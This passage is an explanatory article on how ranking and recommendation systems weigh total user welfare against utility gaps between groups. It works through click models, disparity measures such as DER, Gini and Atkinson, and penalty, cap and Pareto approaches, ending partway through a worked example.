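# Balancing social welfare against utility gaps between groups in ranking and recommendation systems

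## What does a ranking system trade when it weighs total benefit against gaps between groups?

A ranking system orders items for a person to look through. Search engines rank web pages, job sites rank vacancies, and streaming services and social media rank films and posts. People look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom, so the order largely determines what they find. Designers usually aim for the order that is best on average across all users, but that order can still be poor for a small group whose tastes or needs differ from those of the majority. A designer who cares about this has to weigh the total benefit to users against the gap in benefit between groups, because improving one often makes the other worse.

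The problem grew out of information retrieval (IR), the field behind search engines, where relevance alone guided rankings for decades. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, examined the rule that a system should order documents by their probability of being useful, and showed that it holds only under certain assumptions. Platforms later began to rank job applicants, holiday hosts and news sources, who have a stake in where they rank. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed ways to share attention fairly among groups of them. Two papers from 2021 drew on welfare economics, which compares distributions of well-being. Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, applied its tools to groups of users, and Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness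 in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, applied them to individual users and producers together.

### How position turns into attention

The standard description of attention in a ranked list is the position-based model, which splits a click into two events. The person has to look at the position, and then has to like what is there. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, write it as a product:

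P(click on item d at position k) = θ(k) × ζ(d)

Here θ(k) is the probability that someone looks at position k, and ζ(d) is the probability that the item attracts a user with this query or profile. The model assumes that looking depends only on the position, and liking depends only on the match between item and user. If 80% of people look at the second position and 25% of them like the item there, 20% click. But the click rate would also be 20% if 50% looked and 40% of them liked the item, so clicks alone are not enough to determine relevance. One remedy is to show the same item at different positions, ideally at random, and see how the clicks change.

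Such experiments leave little doubt that position matters. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts rotated through the ten places. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of engagement by about 40%. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and their ratings of a post's relevance and quality did not differ significantly with its rank. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger (2022) analysed searches on the travel site Expedia, about 30% of which listed hotels in random order. The more appealing hotels tended to gain more clicks and bookings from a higher place. This fits the product form, since extra attention benefits an item more when people like it.

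Attention weights depend on the interface, however. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that shuffling the top results of an ordinary search on the accommodation site can reduce bookings by 8%, but the same shuffle had no effect on bookings when people searched on a map on their phones. Many streaming services and shops use carousels, which are rows that viewers swipe sideways. In *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026), de Leon-Martinez, Moro and colleagues compared click models with eye-tracking data and found that a model can predict carousel clicks well and still be wrong about where people look. Such errors carry over into any utility figure calculated from attention weights.

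### Utility, group utility and total welfare

The utility of a ranking to one person is the sum, over all items, of the item's relevance to that person times the weight of its position. A common weight is 1/log(1 + rank). Scaled so that the top position counts as 1, it gives the second position 0.63 and the third 0.50. If the first three items have relevance 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 to someone, they add 0.9 + 0.063 + 0.3, or about 1.26, to that person's utility.

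Group utility is the average of this number over the members of a group. Total welfare, W, is the average over the whole population, which is the same as the average of the group utilities with each group weighted by its share of users:

W = (share of A) × (utility of A) + (share of B) × (utility of B)

These definitions involve two choices. The first is what "relevance" stands for. A job site ultimately aims for hires, but these are rare and slow to observe, so the system uses a weighted sum of predicted views, clicks and applications. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Models to Systems* that fairness checks should measure the benefit that finally reaches the user, because equal accuracy in each separate prediction does not guarantee equal benefit. The second choice is to average within groups. Two groups can have the same average while some members of each do very badly,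 so a small gap between groups is weak evidence of how any one person fares. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) compares nine fairness measures and reports that the group versions often fail to show this inequality.

### Why the average favours the larger group

In a small example with invented numbers, a platform has one slot to fill with item x, y or z, and every user sees the same item. Users give it their full attention, so utility equals relevance. Group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%.

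| Item | Utility to A | Utility to B | Total welfare W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |

For x, W is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. For y it is 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68, and for z it is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The gap is the difference between the two groups' utilities, which is the simplest of several disparity measures.

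A platform that maximises W shows x to everyone. Switching to y would raise utility by 0.4 for each member of B and lower it by 0.3 for each member of A. But A has four times as many members as B, so the losses would lower the average by 0.24, while the gains would raise it by only 0.08. Option y would have the higher W only if B made up more than about 43% of users.

The same thing happens down a whole list. When everyone gets one order, W depends only on each item's average relevance across the population, and the best order sorts items by that average. Singh and Joachims state this result for any attention weights that fall with rank. If a less relevant item is above a more relevant one, swapping them gives more attention to the more relevant item, so the total rises. An item that every member of B and no member of A finds relevant has an average relevance of 0.2. It ranks below an item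 with relevance of only 0.26 to A and none to B, which averages 0.208.

W. S. Cooper had noticed the difficulty by 1977, in an example that Robertson's article included and that Li and Zhang (2013) retell in *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents*. Of 150 users, 100 would be happy with any one of nine documents, and the other 50 want only a tenth document. Each of the nine has a 2/3 chance of suiting the next user and the tenth has a 1/3 chance, so sorting by relevance puts the tenth last, and the 50 have to get through nine useless documents first. Moving it to second place helps the 50, but whether it hurts the 100 depends on how utility is defined. If one good document is enough for each person, the 100 lose nothing, since their first document is still in first place. If every relevant document adds to utility, with the logarithmic weights above, the move more than doubles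 the utility of the 50, reduces that of the 100 by about 8%, and lowers total welfare by about 4%.

Wang and Joachims prove that in some ranking problems, every policy that maximises total welfare leaves some user group with zero utility, even though another policy would give every group some utility. In their example, only three positions get any attention, and three near-identical items share the highest average relevance. Those items fill all three positions because showing another item the majority likes adds more to total welfare than showing the first item the minority likes.

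All of this assumes that one rule ranks items for both groups. If the platform could show x to A and y to B, W would rise to 0.92 and the gap would be 0.4, which is better than x on both counts. Modern systems do personalise, but usually by behaviour and interests rather than demographic group. Wang and Joachims note that, for privacy reasons, platforms typically do not know which group a user belongs to. Hsu and colleagues add the legal concern that separate settings for each demographic group would amount to treating people differently because of who they are. In their example, one group on a job site responds to attractive-sounding vacancies and another to vacancies that match their background, so two users with the same record on the site can want different lists. If everyone's clicks and applications are given the same weights, ordinary tuning tends to settle near the majority's preference.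 When the groups want the same things, the same order is best for both.

### Randomised rankings and the producers' side

A platform can use a randomised ranking, which gives each possible order a probability and draws one order for each viewing. If the slot shows x half the time and y half the time, the expected utilities are 0.85 for A and 0.40 for B, W is 0.76 and the gap is 0.45. Varying these probabilities gives a continuous range of compromises between x and y. The figures are averages over many viewings, and any single viewing still shows either x or y.

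Researchers first adopted randomised rankings to benefit the people and firms whose items appear in the list. They benefit from exposure, the attention an item can expect from the positions it occupies. Singh and Joachims give the example of six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, though their average relevance is 0.03 higher. With logarithmic position weights, the men receive on average 0.71 of the top position's attention and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure, which is roughly the difference between the two averages, but as a share of the men's exposure the shortfall is 45%.

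No single ranking of six people can give them equal attention, but choosing at random among several rankings can come close. For this reason, *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains, researchers usually measure exposure over a sequence of rankings or as an expectation over random ones. The same work allows for exceptions. If a recruiter looks at only one list of candidates, once, fairness across lists the recruiter never sees does little for the candidates on that list.

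Closing the gap between user groups does not necessarily close the gap between producer groups, although the two have similar mathematics. Suppose that x, y and z come from three producers and the platform shows each a third of the time. The producers get equal exposure, but group A gets 0.67 and group B gets 0.37, a gap of 0.3. If the platform always shows y, the gap between users shrinks to 0.1, but one producer gets all the exposure. Wang and Joachims prove that this conflict can be as severe as the conflict with total welfare. The best ranking under a rule of fair exposure can leave a user group at zero, and the best ranking for fairness between users can leave a group of items at zero. The effects were slight in their test on 100 films with synthetic user preferences. Optimising for user fairness raised the measure of item unfairness from 0.186 to 0.193, and eliminating item unfairness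 lowered the user-fairness score from 1.447 to 1.437. Some recent work handles both sides in one problem. *Equity by Design?* (2026) focuses on the consumer groups that fall furthest short of their best possible lists, subject to a guaranteed minimum for producers.

### Two meanings of "efficient"

Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. In ranking, those respects can be either the designer's objectives or how each affected person fares, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

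A policy is Pareto-efficient between objectives when no other policy has at least as much total welfare and no more disparity, with a strict improvement in at least one. These policies form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. A policy is Pareto-efficient between people when no other policy makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Wang and Joachims apply this second definition to groups, and Do and colleagues apply it to individuals. The two versions are equivalent in the example because all members of a group have the same utility.

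All three items pass the first test. Item x has the highest W. Item y has a lower W than x but a much smaller gap. Item z has less than half the W of y, but its gap is zero, which neither x nor y matches, so no item beats it on both objectives.

Item z fails the second test. Moving from z to y raises group A from 0.3 to 0.7 and group B from 0.3 to 0.6, so both groups are better off and only the gap between them has got worse. Along the trade-off curve from x to y, group A gives up utility and group B gains some, but from y to z neither group gains. Do and colleagues make this one of their two main objections to choosing a ranking by trading utility against inequality, because the method can select policies that take utility from some people without giving it to anyone else, which is known as levelling down.

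The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Imagine a fourth item worth 0.1 to A and 0.7 to B. It is efficient between people because no other item is worth more to B. But its W is 0.22 and its gap is 0.6, and y has both a higher W and a smaller gap. A designer who looks only at the trade-off curve would therefore never consider this item, even though efficiency between people gives no reason to rule it out.

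The danger that z illustrates mainly affects users. Do and colleagues point out that total exposure is constant for given attention weights and a given number of viewings. Whatever one producer loses, another receives, so equalising exposure cannot leave every producer with less. User utility has no fixed total, because giving one person a worse list does not improve anyone else's.

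## How should the gap between groups be measured?

In the example with items x, y and z, the gap was one group's utility minus the other's. Subtraction is easy to explain and may be enough for two groups on a single service. It is less helpful when a platform has several groups, changes its units of utility, or needs to judge whether a gap of 0.1 is large. Researchers have therefore borrowed other disparity measures from statistics, finance and the economics of income inequality. Which of two systems counts as more equal can depend on the measure, so the choice of measure affects which ranking an optimisation procedure produces.

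### The main formulas

Let u₁ to uₖ be the utilities of k groups, and let ū be their average with each group counted once. The elementary measures are:

- absolute difference = highest u − lowest u
- ratio = lowest u / highest u
- variance = average of (u − ū)² over the groups
- standard deviation = square root of the variance

With two groups, the standard deviation is always half the absolute difference.

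Deviation from equal representation, or DER, compares shares. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, introduced it at the professional network LinkedIn to flag product changes that move groups away from parity:

DER = k/(k − 1) × Σ (uᵢ / Σuⱼ − 1/k)²

The formula calculates each group's share of the sum of the group averages, squares the difference between that share and an equal one, adds up the squares, and multiplies the total by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of groups. This factor makes DER equal 1 when one group has everything, however many groups there are. For item x, the averages are 1.0 and 0.2, so the shares are 0.833 and 0.167. Each share differs from one half by 0.333, so the squares add up to 0.222, and multiplying by 2 gives a DER of 0.444. For y, the shares are 0.538 and 0.462, and DER is only 0.006. For z, it is 0. With two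 groups, the formula reduces to ((u₁ − u₂)/(u₁ + u₂))².

The Gini index, which economists devised for incomes, is the average absolute difference between all pairs, divided by twice the mean. *Multi-FR* (2021) applies it to the exposure of items, and the same formula works for the utilities of groups:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2k²ū)

This measure also works for individual users. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) proposes it for users' click rates, after a simulation with five users and five items. In the simulation, a policy learned from past clicks collected 2,916 clicks and the alternative collected 2,484, but two of the five users had much lower click rates under the learned policy.

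The Atkinson index has a parameter, ε, for how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, give it for n individuals and any ε other than 1:

Atkinson = 1 − (average of uᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of uᵢ)

The numerator is the level of utility that the decision-maker would consider as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For item x, with ε = 2 and everyone at their group's average utility, the average of 1/u is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so the numerator is 1/1.8, or 0.556. Total welfare is 0.84, so the index is 1 − 0.556/0.84, or 0.339. A decision-maker with this ε would give up about 34% of the total benefit to have the rest spread equally. With ε = 0.5, the index is 0.058, and the decision-maker would give up only about 6%.

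Two other measures concentrate on the groups at the bottom. One is simply the utility of the worst-off group. The other is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which in finance means the average loss in the worst outcomes. *Equity by Design?* applies it to groups of consumers. The loss L of a group is the average fraction by which its members fall short of their best possible lists, and G is the number of groups:

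CVaR = minimum over τ of: τ + Σ max(L − τ, 0) / ((1 − α)G)

Only losses above the cut-off τ enter the sum. Suppose five groups have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and α is 0.6. The formula then gives 0.4, the average loss of the worst two groups. At α = 0 it gives the average loss over all groups, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the loss of the worst group. The formula averages over the worst 1 − α fraction of groups, though the paper calls this the worst-α fraction, so a higher α means that fewer groups are averaged.

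| Measure | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ratio (1 = parity) | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| DER | 0.444 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Gini, each group counted once | 0.333 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Gini, groups counted by size | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5, by size | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2, by size | 0.339 | 0.004 | 0 |
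| Worst group's utility (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| CVaR of losses, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

For the last row, group A's best item is x, worth 1.0, and group B's best item is y, worth 0.6. With two groups and α = 0.5, CVaR is the loss of the worse-off group.

Every measure of spread ranks z first because z gives everyone the same benefit. The worst group's utility ranks y first, and CVaR ranks z last, because both depend on the level of benefit as well as how evenly it is spread.

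### Scale, number of groups and group size

If a platform switches from daily to weekly totals and every utility becomes seven times as large, the absolute difference and the standard deviation also grow sevenfold, and the variance grows 49-fold. The ratio, DER, Gini and Atkinson stay the same, a property economists call scale invariance. Hsu and colleagues rejected the plain utility gap partly because it lacks this property, and also because it requires the designer to name a disadvantaged group and covers only two groups. They chose DER instead, and they maximise 1 − DER so that a higher score means more equality. Subtracting the lowest group's utility from the highest's would have worked for any number of groups without naming a disadvantaged one, but the result would still have depended on scale.

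Even when utility is measured in the same units, the standard deviation between groups can be small because a system serves every group poorly. *Stairway to Fairness* tested eight music recommenders, made from four language models with two kinds of prompt each, on 29 groups defined by gender, age and continent. It scored each user's list with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is the position-weighted relevance of a list divided by that of the best possible list. The recommender with the smallest standard deviation between groups, 0.091, also had the lowest average NDCG, 0.198. The recommender with the highest average, 0.463, had a larger standard deviation, 0.130, but its Gini index was less than half as high, at 0.139 against 0.298. Choosing the recommender with the smallest standard deviation would have given the worst-off quarter of groups an average NDCG of 0.043, compared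 with 0.273 under the recommender with the highest average.

A weakness of relative measures is that they need a meaningful zero. If two groups rate their recommendations at 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, DER is 0.020. If the platform numbers the same five answers from 0 to 4, the averages become 3 and 2, and DER doubles to 0.040. The absolute difference is 1 in both cases. This problem affects satisfaction scores, which often have no natural zero, but not counts such as clicks and hires.

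Absolute and relative measures can also move in opposite directions after the same change. Suppose two groups start at 0.60 and 0.40, and a new ranking lifts them to 0.71 and 0.49. The difference grows from 0.20 to 0.22, while DER falls from 0.040 to 0.034. Friedberg and colleagues wanted this behaviour, because they count a change as progress if it raises the share of the group that is behind, even when the group ahead gains more.

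With more than two groups, the absolute difference and the ratio depend only on the highest and lowest utilities. DER uses all the groups, but one group's disadvantage affects it less when there are many groups. If nine groups have utility 1 and a tenth has 0.2, DER is about 0.008. With only two groups, at 1 and 0.2, it is 0.444, even though the worst group's utility is the same in both cases. A platform that tracks many small groups and relies on DER alone could easily overlook a group that gets a fifth of the utility the others get.

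The disagreement over group size is harder to resolve. DER compares averages per person, so a group does not score higher just because it is large. In an example from Friedberg and colleagues, women are 80% of LinkedIn's members and get 50% of confirmed hires, so a man is four times as likely as a woman to have one, and DER is 0.36. But DER does not account for how many people are in each group. If group B shrank from 20% of users to 1% and its remaining members were no better off, DER for item x would still be 0.444, while the Gini index with groups weighted by size would drop from 0.152 to 0.008.

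*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) argues for weighting the gap by group size. In its example, two groups make up 70% and 30% of a population. One classifier (a program that sorts people into categories) gives an average benefit of 0.2 to the large group and 0.4 to the small one, and a second classifier does the reverse. The difference between the group averages is 0.2 in both cases, but the paper's size-weighted index is 0.06 when the large group is behind and 0.04 when the small group is behind. Weighting by size makes sense if every person's shortfall matters equally. But if a platform already neglects minorities because they are few, the index repeats the bias of total welfare by giving less weight to a minority's disadvantage.

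Counting each group once can mislead when some groups are tiny. In *Stairway to Fairness*, groups in the music data had between 1 and 4,260 members. For one recommender, the difference between the highest and lowest group averages was 1.000, the largest possible value, while the Atkinson index between groups was 0.013. One group must have averaged 1 and another 0, which can easily happen when a group has only one or two members. Setting a minimum group size reduces this noise but excludes the smallest groups.

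### The transfer principle

Economists usually require an inequality index to satisfy the transfer principle, which says that the index must fall when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. Gini and Atkinson satisfy it when applied to individuals. The absolute difference satisfies it for two groups, but with more groups, a transfer between two groups in the middle doesn't change it. Such a transfer doesn't change the worst group's utility either. CVaR falls when benefit moves into the worst-off fraction from outside, but transferring loss between two groups of equal size within that fraction doesn't change the average loss.

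DER satisfies the principle when groups are the same size, but not always when they differ. Suppose a large group has utility 0.6, a second group one-ninetieth its size has 0.5, and a third has 0.1. If each member of the large group gives up 0.001, the second group can rise to 0.59. This moves utility from better-off to worse-off people, but DER rises from 0.146 to 0.147 because two of the three groups are now well above the third. The effect is small, but it shows that DER measures inequality among groups, which does not always follow inequality among people.

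| Measure | Same if all utilities double | Group size counts | Effect of a transfer to a worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | No | No | Only if the highest or lowest group takes part |
| Ratio | Yes | No | Only if the highest or lowest group takes part |
| Standard deviation | No | Optional | Falls |
| DER | Yes | No | Falls for groups of equal size |
| Gini | Yes | Optional | Falls |
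| Atkinson | Yes | Yes, when applied to people | Falls |
| Worst group's utility | No | No | Rises only if the worst group gains |
| CVaR of relative losses | Yes | No | Falls only if benefit enters the worst-off fraction |

### Inequality inside groups

All of these measures miss differences between members of the same group when they start from group averages. The standard deviation, Gini and Atkinson can instead take each person's utility as input, but then they mix differences between groups with differences inside them. Speicher and colleagues recommend a family of indices that keeps the two apart, the generalised entropy indices. For n people with benefits bᵢ and mean μ, and a constant c other than 0 or 1:

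E = Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^c − 1] / (n c(c − 1))

When c = 2, this measure is half the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). DER belongs to the same family and equals 2E/(k − 1) when each group average counts as one person.

The index splits exactly into two parts, where group g has n_g members, mean μ_g and internal inequality E_g:

- within groups: Σ (n_g/n) × (μ_g/μ)^c × E_g
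- between groups: Σ (n_g/n) × [(μ_g/μ)^c − 1] / (c(c − 1))

The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group, with weights that depend on the group's size and average. The Gini index does not split exactly into these two parts, because it leaves a remainder when the best-served members of a poorer group do better than the worst-served members of a richer one.

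Closing the gap between groups can widen the gaps inside them. Suppose two groups of equal size start with everyone in A at a utility of 0.8 and everyone in B at 0.6. With c = 2 the index is 0.010, all of it between groups. A new ranking lifts half of B to 1.0 and leaves the other half at 0.6. Both groups now average 0.8, so the between-group part is zero, but total inequality has risen to 0.016, all of it inside B. Few people would object, because nobody is worse off. But the platform could also bring B's average to 0.8 by raising three-quarters of the group to 0.95 and lowering the rest to 0.35. The between-group part would again be zero, and the index would be 0.026. A between-group measure gives both changes the same score, even though the second makes a quarter of B worse off.

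Speicher and colleagues prove a general version, comparing the policy with the least total inequality to the policy with the smallest between-group part, both under the same limit on accuracy. If their between-group parts differ, the second policy has more inequality within groups and more in total. Its total cannot be lower, because the first policy has the lowest possible total. The totals cannot be equal either, because both policies would then have the least total inequality, and Speicher and colleagues break such ties by choosing the one with the smaller between-group part, so the between-group parts would not differ. The second policy's total must therefore be higher, and since its between-group part is lower, its within-group part must account for the increase. The proof does not establish how large the effect is.

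They also tested it on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,786 criminal defendants, by training classifiers under increasingly strict limits on the difference in error rates between white and non-white defendants. As the difference shrank, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and over part of the range total inequality rose too. In an earlier test on the same data without these limits, the between-group part of inequality never exceeded about 0.01, while total inequality reached nearly 0.6. Some of this imbalance comes from how they define benefit. Each defendant's benefit is 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the prediction was too harsh, correct or too lenient, so even people with the same chance of an error end up with different benefits.

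Evidence from recommenders shows a similar pattern and has a similar weakness. *Stairway to Fairness* gives an example of two groups, with 11 and 901 users, whose average NDCG was 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini index was 0.037 between the groups and 0.446 across individual users. In the study's main tests, inequality within groups was nearly as large as inequality among all users for every grouping tested. But these scores come from one list of ten items per user, checked against a limited record of what the user later chose. In the film data, even the recommender with the most hits had none for 62% of users. That alone makes its Gini index across individuals at least 0.62, and the measured value was 0.705. Much of the measured inequality may therefore be luck, which would even out over many lists per user and has less effect on averages over large groups.

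The between-group part also depends on how finely the analyst divides the population. Speicher and colleagues prove that it never shrinks when the analyst splits groups further, for example by dividing racial groups by gender. If every person is a separate group, it equals total inequality. *Stairway to Fairness* similarly found that gaps tended to grow on several measures as the researchers combined more attributes to define groups. Between-group scores from two platforms are therefore comparable only if the platforms use similar groups.

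### Utility compared with what?

Every formula so far takes utility as given, but a designer has to decide whether to compare raw utility or utility relative to the best each user could have had. In the example, A's best item is worth 1.0 and B's best is worth 0.6. Dividing by these figures changes the picture:

| Item | A, share of its best | B, share of its best | Difference | Ratio | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
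| x | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.250 |
| y | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| z | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.063 |

Under y, group B is behind in raw utility, with 0.6 against 0.7 for A. In relative terms A is behind, because it gives up 30% of the utility it could have had while B gives up nothing. The gap under z is also no longer zero. Item z is now the most equal by absolute difference, but y is the most equal by the ratio and DER.

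The reversal can also come from the choice between two relative baselines, both used in *Equity by Design?*. Most of its objectives divide the relevance a consumer receives by the relevance of the consumer's single best item, but its CVaR objective divides by the relevance of the best possible list. Suppose lists have three places that get equal attention. A user with mainstream tastes has three favourites with relevance 0.9 each, and a user with niche tastes has items with relevance 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. To give all producers some exposure, the platform shows the mainstream user two favourites and an item with relevance 0.1, for a total of 1.9. It shows the niche user the items with relevance 0.6 and 0.2 and one with relevance 0, for a total of 0.8. Dividing by the single best item gives the mainstream user 2.11 and the niche user 1.33, so the niche user is behind. Dividing by the best list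 gives them 0.70 and 0.89, so the mainstream user is behind.

Raw utility shows which group ends up with less, even when the cause is a catalogue that has little for its members. Relative utility isolates the ranking step by comparing each user's list with the best list the ranker could have shown them. If a job site has few vacancies for nurses, a perfect ranking for nurses has a relative utility of 100% even though they find little work there. Relative utility also depends on predicted relevance. If the system has learned too little about a group to predict what its members would like, it underestimates the utility of their best list, which makes their actual list look better than it is. Studies that use NDCG use a relative baseline, because NDCG divides by the score of the ideal ranking.

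### Scores that disagree, stop short or barely move

Even a measure with sensible properties can be hard to interpret in practice. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) examines more than 29 fairness measures, both mathematically and on data. One problem is that two measures can have the same theoretical range, from 0 for perfectly fair to 1 for completely unfair, but produce scores in very different parts of it. In a case Rampisela cites, one measure scored a set of systems between 0 and 0.04, while another scored the same systems between 0.6 and 1. The systems would look almost perfectly fair on the first measure and seriously unfair on the second.

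Some measures also cannot reach the ends of their range. Rampisela found this mainly in measures of exposure for individual items, because the lists have a limited number of places. Suppose 10 users each get a list of 10 items from a catalogue of 1,000. At most 100 items can appear, so at least 900 get no exposure and the Gini index cannot fall below 0.9. The index cannot reach its maximum either, because no item appears twice in the same list. Rampisela works out the scores of the fairest and least fair recommendations possible, then rescales the measure so that these become 0 and 1. This does not work for every measure. Some have other faults, such as a division by zero or a score that depends on how the system represents items internally.

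These findings do not carry over directly to gaps between user groups, but similar limits exist there. With two groups counted once each, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, even if one group has everything. If a platform can choose only between x and y and does not randomise, the smallest absolute difference it can achieve is 0.1. A measure that squares small gaps can also be close to zero when one group gets noticeably less than another. DER is only 0.003 when a group gets 10% less and 0.012 when it gets 20% less. A penalty based on DER is therefore very weak near parity unless its weight is large.

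In *Stairway to Fairness*, the Atkinson index between user groups ranged only from 0.002 to 0.017 across eight music recommenders, although their average NDCG ranged from 0.198 to 0.463. On job data, where hits were rare, the average for the worst-off quarter of groups was 0 for all eight recommenders, so this measure could not be used to compare them. By contrast, on film data, a measure based on cross-entropy, a way of comparing two distributions, gave six recommenders scores between 0.03 and 0.24 and the other two about 660. With ε above 1, a single user with zero utility pushes the Atkinson index to its maximum of 1, which makes it uninformative. The LinkedIn simulations of Saint-Jacques and colleagues avoid this because they use values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99.

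Rampisela also found that some measures nearly duplicate each other while others rank the same systems in conflicting orders, so adding more measures does not necessarily add information. *Stairway to Fairness* tested whether a measure of inequality among individuals could replace one of inequality among groups for ranking systems by fairness. No measure of individual inequality gave an order equivalent to that of any group measure on all three datasets. Rampisela concludes that some measures are better suited to comparing systems than to judging one system alone. To claim that its gap is small, and not just smaller than last month's, a platform needs to know the range of scores possible with its own users and items.

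## How can the two goals be combined in one problem?

A disparity measure gives each policy a second score alongside its total welfare, and the two scores usually favour different policies. The designer needs a rule for weighing them against each other. Most rules take one of four forms:

- penalised objective: maximise W − λD
- cap: maximise W among the policies with D ≤ c
- concave welfare function: maximise Σ s_g f(u_g), where s_g is the share of users in group g, u_g is their utility, and f has diminishing returns
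- trade-off curve: compute every policy that is Pareto-efficient between objectives, then let someone choose

The example with items x, y and z shows how they differ. D is the absolute difference between the two groups unless stated otherwise.

### A price on the gap

The penalised objective deducts λ from total welfare for each unit of disparity D. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) weights utility by a and disparity by 1 − a, which is equivalent to setting λ = (1 − a)/a. One of the methods Do and colleagues compare with their own is a penalised objective in which D is the standard deviation of exposure.

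In the example, x scores 0.84 − 0.8λ, y scores 0.68 − 0.1λ and z scores 0.30. Items x and y tie at λ = 0.16/0.7, or about 0.229. Item x scores highest below that value, y scores highest between it and λ = 3.8, and z scores highest above 3.8, even though z leaves both groups worse off than y.

The switch from x to y stays abrupt even if the platform can randomise between them. If it shows x with probability p and y otherwise, W is 0.68 + 0.16p and the gap is 0.1 + 0.7p. The score then changes at a constant rate of 0.16 − 0.7λ as p increases, so the best choice is p = 0 or p = 1, unless that rate is zero and every p is equally good. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows more generally, for a class of sequential decisions, that a weighted sum of objectives always has an optimum at a corner of the set of possible outcomes.

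Raising λ from 0.22 to 0.23 therefore cuts the gap from 0.8 to 0.1 and total welfare from 0.84 to 0.68, and no λ makes a policy in between the single best choice. A real service has many more possible rankings, so its jumps are usually smaller. Penalising the square of the gap would avoid the jump. When the best policy is a mixture of x and y, its gap would then be about 0.114/λ, so λ = 0.38 would give a gap of 0.3.

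Randomised rankings also make D ambiguous. Suppose a platform shows an item worth 1 to A and 0 to B half the time, and an item worth 0 to A and 1 to B the other half. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap between the averages is 0, but the gap in each viewing is 1. Singh and colleagues associate the gap between averages with long sessions, in which one query leads to many rankings. They use the gap in each viewing because a query normally produces only one ranking. The two calculations agree for x and y, since group A is ahead under both items.

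### A cap and its price

With a cap, the designer sets the largest acceptable gap and maximises welfare within it. If the cap is 0.3, the platform needs 0.1 + 0.7p = 0.3, so it shows x about 29% of the time and y 71%. Group A gets 0.79, group B gets 0.49, and W is about 0.726. A cap is easier to explain than λ because it is in the same units as the gap. In this example, a small change in the cap also changes the policy only slightly.

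The two forms are closely related. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxation Perspective for Fair Re-ranking*, write them side by side and connect them with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constraint into a penalty:

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over policies of: W − λ(D − c)

If a policy breaks the cap, D − c is positive, so a large enough λ can make its score arbitrarily low. This cannot happen to policies within the cap. At the solution, λ is the rate at which W would rise if the designer loosened the cap, which economists call a shadow price. Loosening the cap from 0.30 to 0.31 raises W by 0.0023, or 0.229 per unit of gap. The penalised objective switches from x to y at this same value.

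For any cap between 0.1 and 0.8, each unit of gap removed lowers welfare by 0.229. Below 0.1 the platform has to mix y with z, and the loss per unit jumps to 3.8. Above 0.8 the loss is 0, because x already satisfies the cap. A designer can use this rate to check a proposed cap. For example, tightening the cap slightly, from 0.1 to 0.05, loses nearly 17 times as much welfare per unit of gap removed as tightening it around 0.3.

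A theorem in *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* guarantees that a suitable λ exists when the problem is convex. For rankings, convexity requires that a mixture of any two allowed policies is also allowed, which randomising makes possible. A cap on DER meets this condition too. With two groups, DER ≤ c means the utilities differ by at most √c times their sum, and any mixture of two policies within this limit is also within it. A penalty on DER is less convenient, because W − λ × DER is not concave in the utilities and can have several separate peaks.

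### Options that no weight selects

Now add an item v, worth 0.8 to A and 0.36 to B. Its W is 0.712 and its gap is 0.44. Suppose the platform must show everyone the same item and cannot randomise. Item v gives less welfare than x but a smaller gap, and more welfare than y but a larger gap. No item beats it on both objectives, so it is Pareto-efficient between objectives.

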